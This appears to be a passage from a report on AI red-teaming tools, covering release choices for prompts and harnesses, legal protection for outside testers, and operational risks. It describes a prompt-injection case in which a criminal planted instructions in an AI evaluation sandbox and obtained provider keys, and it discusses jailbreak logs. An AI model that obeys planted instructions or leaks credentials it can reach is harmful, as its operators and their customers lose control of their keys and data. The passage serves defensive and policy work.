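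Some researchers withhold their prompts, which makes the work harder to misuse but harder to check, and deprives other developers of training data. Mazeika and colleagues withheld less from HarmBench. They edited the background material to remove details that could have helped a criminal, and they published only hashes of the copyrighted texts, which are enough to check whether a model has reproduced them. Hashes wouldn't work for weapon instructions, which a model can phrase in many different ways.

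Gated access would give the full material only to approved researchers. It suits the most dangerous prompts, but somebody has to vet the applicants, and independent testers and small companies would probably find it hardest to qualify. One leak would end the protection. A delay before publication is easier to arrange but worthwhile only if the developers use the time to improve their models or filters.

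Licence terms do the least to prevent misuse. Lopez Munoz and colleagues ask people to use PyRIT legally and to report weaknesses to the model's developer, but its MIT licence doesn't require either. A stricter licence would mostly restrain companies with legal departments. Fang and colleagues call for responsible release practices without specifying any, and their code is public.

The case for publishing is strongest for harnesses, judges, reports and well-known attacks, since these help defenders far more than attackers. It is weaker for a new attack that works on current models, and weakest for prompts that have already gotten models to produce dangerous technical instructions. Developers can decide separately whether to publish each, because the tools store attacks and test material separately from the code that runs them.

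### The legal position of outside testers

PyRIT's licence does not give users permission to attack a particular service. A researcher who tests a shop's chatbot without asking may break the terms of both the shop and the company that supplies the model. A provider may also close the researcher's account, since the prompts can look exactly like a criminal's.

The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't prevent companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. Its definition of good-faith research also refers to security flaws, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's tendency to give racist advice counts as one.

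Researchers also sought an exemption from the part of US copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. The Copyright Office declined to recommend one in October 2024, reasoning that the obstacles researchers described, such as suspended accounts, came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from that law.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies protect researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. Under a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue these researchers. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension.

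A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance. They also suggest that anyone a company suspends should have a fair way to appeal. Advance approval would help academics more than hobbyists, who have no institution to vouch for them. It would not change the shop's rights, so a researcher would still need the shop's permission to probe its customer records.

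### Risks to the people who run the tools

A red-teaming tool is often itself a worthwhile target for attackers, because it holds keys to several AI services, a list of a system's weaknesses and a large amount of harmful text.

Some tools are easy to expose by accident. Agent Security Index warns that AI-Infra-Guard's web platform has no authentication and should not be reachable from the internet. Anyone who found an exposed copy could presumably start scans at the owner's expense or read the results.

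Teams also need to protect their logs. They can keep PyRIT's records in a shared online database or export them to files, which helps colleagues study a failure. But the records also pair each working jailbreak with the harmful reply it produced. If the camping shop's log leaked before the shop had fixed its chatbot, a thief would get tested instructions for attacking it and perhaps some real customer data.

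Reading the logs can be distressing. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that red teamers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing material. They recommend letting people step away when they need to and providing mental health support.

The tools also process text from strangers, which can contain instructions. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI company's automated evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment for running tests, and obtained the credentials stored there, including working keys for several AI providers. The criminal then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation software, but any tool has this weakness if a model inside it can both read untrusted text and access valuable keys.

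Jailbreak Foundry faces the same risk from the papers and code that its agents read. Fang and colleagues suggest inspecting downloaded code in isolation and checking the agents' intermediate results more strictly.

Faults in supporting software add to the danger. In June 2026, Zenity Labs reported that attackers were trying to run their own code with full privileges and steal keys by exploiting LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to many models. JailbreakBench uses LiteLLM to query models, although the findings concern LiteLLM's guardrail and connection tests, not JailbreakBench. Google Threat Intelligence Group also describes criminals who compromise the software that AI products depend on and then try to move into the rest of a company's network.

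A tester can reduce the damage by running the toolkit on an isolated machine, with a separate key that has a low spending limit and no access to real customer records.
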